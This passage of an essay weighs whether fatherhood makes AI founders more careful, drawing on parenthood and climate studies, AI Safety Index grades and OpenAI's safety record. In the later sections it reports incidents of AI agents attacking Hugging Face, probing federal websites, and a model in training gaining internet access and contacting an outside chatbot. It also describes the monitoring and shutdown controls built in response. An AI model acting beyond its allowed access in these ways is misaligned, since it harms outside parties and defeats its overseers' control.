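German evidence gives the time explanation slightly more support. Zoch (2025) found that parents' concern about the environment and climate fell a little in the first years after a birth, then recovered and rose slightly above its earlier level. The environmental part of the study used 108,340 interviews with 12,198 people, according to the German science news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft.

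Grandparents provide a better test, because most of them do not look after a baby day and night. Voorintholt and colleagues studied 6,216 British parents aged 40 to 79, of whom 562 became grandparents between surveys six years apart. They asked the parents whether the effects of climate change were too far in the future to worry about. Becoming a grandparent made no detectable difference to their answers.

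The researchers checked this result with a natural experiment. Women tend to have children at a younger age than men, so people whose first child is a girl tend to become grandparents sooner. The researchers compared people by the sex of their first child and again found no effect on worry about the climate. This method works only if having a daughter does not itself change that worry, but the weak evidence for a daughters effect in Congress makes this easier to believe. Bengio thought of his grandson when ChatGPT alarmed him, but becoming a grandparent does not seem to make most people worry more about distant dangers.

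*Valuing the Future* (Gazmararian, 2024) provides the main contrary evidence, from a survey of the same 9,500 American adults in 2010, 2012 and 2014. Support for immediate action on climate change rose by 4.3 percentage points among people who became parents, relative to similar people who did not. The new parents' support had not been rising before the birth, and people who already had children showed no such change.

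Gazmararian also ran experiments to find out why this change happens. When parents wrote in a journal about their children, they gave more weight to the future and became more supportive of climate policy. This is the most direct evidence that thinking about a child can lengthen a parent's time horizon.

These results may be compatible with the British ones, because a parent can tell an interviewer that the government should act without giving up the time it takes to catch a bus with a baby. However, only 187 people in the American survey became parents, so a 4.3-point change amounts to about eight of them changing their minds. A much larger project, *A Comprehensive Test of the Green Parenthood Effect*, combined five studies of 49,164 people. Parents cared more about their legacy than non-parents did, and reminding them that they were parents increased that concern, but environmental attitudes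 did not differ reliably in either comparison.

### When a child is watching

Parents might still act differently if something reminded them of their child as they decided. Fornwagner and Hauser (2021), in *Climate Action for (My) Children*, gave 368 parents in Innsbruck, Austria, €69 each to keep or spend on planting up to 46 trees, which would probably live for at least 120 years. The researchers chose at random who would watch each parent decide.

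| Who watched | Average number of trees bought |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 37.1 |
| An adult stranger | 37.1 |
| A child the parent did not know | 38.2 |
| The parent's own child | 39.6 |

Parents bought the most trees when their own child was watching, but the difference of 2.5 trees could have been due to chance. After Fornwagner and Hauser adjusted for characteristics such as education and employment, the difference rose to 3.7 trees and was borderline statistically significant. Two-thirds of the parents bought all 46 trees, so they could not have bought more, regardless of who was watching.

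Even a clear effect would have been hard to interpret, because a parent might buy more trees to look good in front of a child rather than to protect the child's future. The parents who decided in private were also very generous, perhaps because the money had come as a surprise. Everyone in the experiment had children, so it can't show whether parents give more than other people.

A wish to be remembered may lead people to care about future generations even if they have no children. Zaval, Markowitz and Weber (2015), in *How Will I Be Remembered?*, asked about half of 312 American adults to write a short essay on what they wanted future generations to remember them for. All participants then decided how much of a possible $10 bonus to give to an environmental charity. Those who had written the essay offered an average of $3.34, compared with $2.31 for the others.

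The instructions asked the essay writers to think of ways they would help future generations, while the others wrote nothing. Some of the difference may have come from the suggestion that they should help, rather than from a wish for fame. Most participants would also never receive the bonus, so their promises cost them little. Zaval and colleagues measured the effect within minutes and do not know how long it would last. A founder who thinks about posterity once, in an interview, may no longer be thinking about it when the company next discusses a release date.

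### From household habits to AI companies

A billionaire founder can pay for as much childcare as his family needs, so the small decline in ordinary parents' green habits is weak evidence of how fatherhood would change him. The results for attitudes and for grandparents are harder to dismiss. They suggest that many people can gain a child or grandchild without thinking more about distant dangers, even when doing so would require no sacrifice.

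Parents of young children have another good excuse for inaction that founders lack. The world emits nearly 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so a couple who saved 718 kg would make no difference their child could notice. They could love the child and still decide that taking the bus to cut emissions was pointless. A founder who delays a dangerous model might change their own child's prospects much more.

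This difference could make founders respond more strongly than ordinary parents. In further experiments, Zaval and colleagues found signs that thinking about a legacy changes behaviour only when people feel they have some control over the outcome. But founders may not feel they have that control. Musk says he couldn't stop AI even if he wanted to, which puts him in much the same position as a parent who thinks one family's emissions don't matter.

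The Austrian parents gave up at most €69 that they had not expected to receive, whereas a founder who pauses development could lose a lead worth billions. Climate change is a better comparison for slow harms from AI, such as a gradual loss of human control, than for a catastrophe that a founder expects within five years. A danger that close would threaten children who are already alive, much as the draft did.

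Parents who want to reduce their emissions know that driving less will help, but AI founders disagree on whether going slowly is safer. If having a child made two founders care equally about the year 2100, one might delay a model and the other might buy more computing power.

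## What the record of AI companies shows

The decisions of AI companies can show what a founder does with a dangerous model, which studies of legislators and parents cannot. If having a child makes a founder more careful, the company should tighten its safety rules afterwards, even when its rivals do not and no accident or new law prompts it to. Companies whose leaders have more at stake should also be safer than similar companies whose leaders have less.

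Having a child could make a founder more careful, more hurried or more determined to stay in control, so someone who believes personal stakes matter could explain almost any decision afterwards unless they had said beforehand which change they expected. The people who told Altman that he would make better decisions as a father made a clearer prediction, which could be checked against the record.

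### Grades for nine companies

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* compares how nine companies handle the dangers of their technology. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
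| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders test a company's models before release. Seven experts then gave letter grades in six domains, each grading only the domains they knew well and deciding how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains. OpenAI fell 0.02 points short of a C+, which is worth 2.3.

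These grades partly measure how open a company is. Information sharing counts for as much as existential safety, and one of its ten indicators is whether the company answered the Future of Life Institute's survey. The first year xAI did not answer was 2026. The institute admits that it often can't tell whether a company has poor safety practices or just says little about them, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

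Companies led by fathers did not get obviously better grades. Altman, Zuckerberg and Musk all have children, and their companies came second, fourth and seventh. Musk has argued more loudly than the others that children give people a stake in the future, yet the reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

The ranking also changed too quickly for fatherhood to explain the changes. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, although Zuckerberg and Musk were fathers at both dates. Meta did not improve its grade in existential safety, the domain most relevant to the question. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) named Meta and xAI among the companies with the worst grades in that domain, and both still had an F there in July 2026.

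Even a perfect match between family life and safety grades would prove little. Suppose a researcher ranks seven companies on safety, and the bottom two are the only ones whose leaders share some trait, such as having no children. There are 21 ways to pick two out of seven, so chance alone would put that pair at the bottom one time in 21. With nine companies, it would happen one time in 36.

The researcher could have tried many traits, including marriage, bereavement, the number of children and the sex of the eldest. If ten unrelated traits each had a one in 21 chance of lining up this way, at least one would do so about 39 per cent of the time.

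The leaders also differ in ways that have nothing to do with their families. Musk is about 14 years older than Altman and much richer. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend on AI. Anthropic's founders wanted a company that put safety first, which could explain its grade regardless of their private lives. Country matters too, since the institute says the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation.

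An analyst who wanted to adjust for age, wealth, company type, founding purpose and country would have to estimate a number for each. With the leader's stake and a starting level, that makes seven numbers to estimate from only nine companies, so small changes in the grades could produce very different answers.

A company also has more than one leader. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman of OpenAI helped fund a political group that set out to discourage AI regulation, although Altman has called for slower development. If they want different things, OpenAI's grade is a poor measure of what either wants.

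### OpenAI before and after February 2025

Comparing OpenAI with its own past avoids some of these problems, because Altman led it for almost the whole period and its country and founding purpose stayed the same. Altman announced his son's birth on 22 February 2025, in a post quoted in PinkNews' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman welcomes baby with husband* (2025). The table lists the company's main safety decisions before and after that date.

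| Date | What OpenAI did | Its stated reason | Other likely reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Closed its long-term safety team | To integrate the work with its other research | Departures and a fight over computing power |
| May 2024 | Created a board committee that can delay releases | Better oversight | Loss of trust after the 2023 board crisis |
| *February 2025* | *Altman's son is born* | | |
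| April 2025 | Revised its Preparedness Framework | Lessons from testing and outside experts | Competition |
| May 2026 | Published a Frontier Governance Framework | New laws in California and Europe | A wish to reassure regulators |
| August 2026 | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training | A cyberattack and a model with dangerous hacking skills | Existing rules and political pressure |
| September 2026 | Paused its most advanced training again | A model had gained access to the internet | Political pressure |
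| September to November 2026 | Set stricter rules for training | Lessons from the incidents | Fear of lawsuits and regulation |

In 2024, OpenAI closed the team that had been looking for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports that the company said it had begun moving the work into its research teams weeks earlier. But Jan Leike, who had led the team with Sutskever, wrote when he resigned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power.

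Five people familiar with the team's work supported him and told Fortune (2024) that the shortage got worse after the fight between Altman and the board in November 2023. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman, so that conflict could have hurt the team as much as any lack of interest in the distant future.

The comparison depends on its starting point. If 2024 was an unusually bad year for safety at OpenAI, the company would probably have improved afterwards even if Altman had not had a child, just as a sports team often does better after a terrible season.

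### The first revision after the birth

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's set of rules for testing and restricting models that could do severe harm. The company revised it on 15 April 2025, less than two months after Altman announced his child's birth. The timing is weak evidence that the birth influenced the revision, because if a company makes one important safety decision every four months, there is an even chance that one will fall within two months after any given date.

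The revision had also started before the birth. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), dated 7 February, announced that the company was working on a new version with different risk thresholds. The birth could still have influenced the final text. Altman already knew by then that he was going to be a father, and expecting a child might change a person too, so no single date cleanly separates the periods before and after a possible effect.

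The new rules didn't clearly make OpenAI more careful, though they changed less than Fortune's (2025) account suggests. According to Fortune, the company had previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing "high" risk models with suitable safeguards. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so a very capable model with strong protections could already have been rated "medium" and released. Under the new rules, OpenAI first assesses a model's abilities and then decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

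A new clause about competitors more clearly loosened OpenAI's rules. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. The company promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to stay more protective than the other developer. It described the clause as a response to changes in the field. The obvious alternative explanation is that OpenAI did not want to lose customers because of strict rules.

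OpenAI also removed persuasion, meaning AI's ability to change what people believe, from the dangers the framework covers. It said it would handle persuasion through other rules, such as limits on political campaigning. To be covered, a danger now had to meet five criteria, including that its harm be "instantaneous or irremediable", which excludes slow harms that people could still undo.

Having a child should change a founder's thinking most about slow harms. OpenAI narrowed its main safety rules in this area just when the theory predicts more concern. A founder could care more about slow harms and still think other rules would address them better, but nothing in the company's explanation suggests that Altman's son affected the decision.

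OpenAI (2026) says it wrote the framework it published in May 2026 to show how its practices matched emerging legal requirements. That is a simpler explanation than a founder's personal stake in the future, because laws apply to chief executives whether or not they have children.

### The pauses of 2026

The pauses fit the prediction better than anything OpenAI did in 2025, because they were costly and slowed the company down. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, an AI start-up. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework.

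Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for doing well) on the newest models the company planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI also extended its automatic monitoring to all reinforcement learning in which models above a certain level of ability used tools. It estimated that the monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models being monitored.

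In July, the Future of Life Institute reported that the companies calling for a slowdown wanted their competitors to stop too, and that none would commit to moving first. A month later, OpenAI disclosed that it had unilaterally stopped some of its training. This is some evidence against the view that competition leaves a chief executive no choice. However, a two-week delay sets a company back much less than a two-year one, and OpenAI continued some work on Astra under stricter controls.

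OpenAI would have had good reasons to pause even if Altman had not had a son. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. The rules in force before the birth already barred OpenAI from continuing to develop a model whose risk remained above "high" after safeguards. OpenAI later decided that Astra had reached the critical level, the first of its models to do so. Its *Path to Astra* says that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the protections.

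The second pause followed a similar pattern. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that it came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. OpenAI's later account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, dates the pause from 20 September and says that a research model had gained limited internet access. The two accounts differ on the timing and the immediate cause, but neither mentions Altman's private life.

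Training resumed on 1 October, with the most advanced models cut off from the internet. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days earlier, had proposed that the company write a structured, evidence-based argument about the risks before continuing any such training run. By November, OpenAI also required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before its release.

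Its engineers also built a central control system. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the system can stop a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system must approve every research task before the model can produce an answer. If the system fails, it blocks all requests from research on the most advanced models until it works again. According to the company, a monitoring model had caught the September incident, in which a model in training contacted an outside chatbot.

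These rules deal with failures that had just happened. A company whose model had got onto the internet by mistake would probably cut the connection no matter who was in charge. OpenAI also faced pressure from lawmakers and experts, and Munis had reported in February that OpenAI was preparing for a possible sale of shares to the public. Another cyberattack could have made those shares much less valuable.

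Altman had been a father for about 18 months when OpenAI disclosed the first pause. Anyone who claims that his son's birth caused the pause would have to explain why it came so long after the birth and just after the attack on Hugging Face. It is more plausible that fatherhood made Altman react more strongly to the attack. But nobody can observe how he would have reacted without a child, so the record shows only that the pauses came after the birth.

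### Similar changes under other leaders

Economists often deal with this problem by using a comparison group. They measure how much a company changed after an event, then subtract the change over the same period at a similar company where the event did not happen. The remaining difference might be due to the event.

As a rough comparison, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out what safeguards the company needs as its models become more capable. Version 3.0 weakened an earlier commitment to pause. The reviewers for the AI Safety Index urged Anthropic to reverse the change, but did not connect it with any event in a founder's family.

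OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger levels. Some cited what competitors might do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as the voluntary safety system eroding before governments had put a durable alternative in place.

Four companies with different leaders therefore moved in the same direction. If Anthropic weakened its rules about as much as OpenAI did, there is almost no difference between the two companies to attribute to Altman having a son. The same is true of the later slowdown, since Anthropic also delayed training in 2026.

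There is no common unit for measuring these changes, so subtracting one company's change from another's can only give an approximate result. The companies also watch each other, so if fatherhood had made Altman more careful and Anthropic had then copied OpenAI, comparing the two companies would hide a real effect. But the companies have cited competition and security incidents as reasons for the changes, and both would affect several companies at once.

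Zuckerberg's case covers a much longer period. In the 2015 letter about giving away his shares, he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, told their newborn daughter that she had given them a reason to think about the world they hoped she would live in. They wrote that the greatest problems called for investments lasting 25, 50 or even 100 years. If Zuckerberg meant it, having a child had at least made him think about the distant future.

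However, the letter was mainly about how the couple would use their money, in areas such as education and medicine. Facebook had set up its AI research laboratory two years before the birth. In 2023 and 2024, the company, now called Meta, released powerful models that anyone could download and change. Zuckerberg argued that this would stop a few companies from controlling the technology. In 2025 he announced that Meta would pursue superintelligence, and said it would have to be careful about which models it released openly.

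Zuckerberg was a father throughout, so having a child cannot by itself explain why his policy on open models changed. Competition and the models' growing abilities are more likely reasons. A devoted father could also have defended either policy, since releasing models openly might protect his daughter from living under a technological monopoly and restricting them might protect her from criminals who would misuse them.

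His letter and Meta's later conduct therefore show only that one came before the other. They suggest that a founder can write sincerely about the next century without giving outsiders any way to predict his company's behavior over the next decade.

### Products that children use

Perhaps parenthood affects products for children even if it has little effect on how a company trains its most advanced models. Parents see directly how screens affect their children, and the chief executive of a technology company can order changes to a product without waiting for an international agreement. Altman said his feelings about feeds and iPads had "changed hugely", so OpenAI is a natural company to examine for this effect.

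The company was already interested in families before Altman's son was born. In an update of 7 February 2025, it described a partnership with Common Sense Media, an organisation that advises parents about technology, to produce materials for families and teachers. According to Fortune (2025), Altman said in June 2025 that he had used ChatGPT "constantly" in the first weeks after the birth. At that stage, fatherhood seems to have made him a more enthusiastic user of ChatGPT.

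In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. The next month, OpenAI introduced parental controls that let parents link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable, and receive an alert if the system detected signs of serious distress. OpenAI also said it was building a system to estimate users' ages, and Altman wrote that the company would put safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers.

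When OpenAI announced the controls, it said that some of this work was already under way, so the lawsuit may have sped up the work without starting it. Altman becoming a father may have done the same. But other companies took similar steps at about the same time. In November 2025, Character.AI, a chatbot company that families had also sued, stopped allowing people under 18 to have open-ended conversations with its characters. The risk of losing in court or driving away worried parents is enough to explain both companies' decisions.

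When Altman described what fatherhood had made vivid to him, he was talking about small children, but OpenAI designed most of these protections for teenagers. The company's terms bar children under 13 from using ChatGPT, and Altman's son will not turn 13 until 2038.

OpenAI's record on feeds is harder to reconcile with Altman's remarks. At the end of September 2025, when his son was seven months old, the company launched Sora, an app with a continuous feed of AI-generated videos. The app included limits on scrolling for teenagers, which a worried father might well have wanted, but Altman could have decided not to launch a feed at all. He did not describe his change of feeling until April 2026, and he may not have felt so strongly when OpenAI launched the app.

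According to the Future of Life Institute, families have brought a growing number of wrongful-death claims against AI companies, including OpenAI and Google. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors. Hashim and Irwin report that the states used a consumer-protection approach modelled on New Mexico's case against Meta, whose chief executive has been a father since 2015. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. If the states are right, having a chief executive with a young child did not prevent OpenAI from harming minors.

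The lawsuits also give OpenAI a strong financial reason to add more protections, and it would have that reason whoever ran the company. Having a son may have made Altman more willing to listen to other parents. But OpenAI introduced its first parental controls seven months after the birth and about a month after the first family sued, so the timing doesn't establish that fatherhood influenced the decision.
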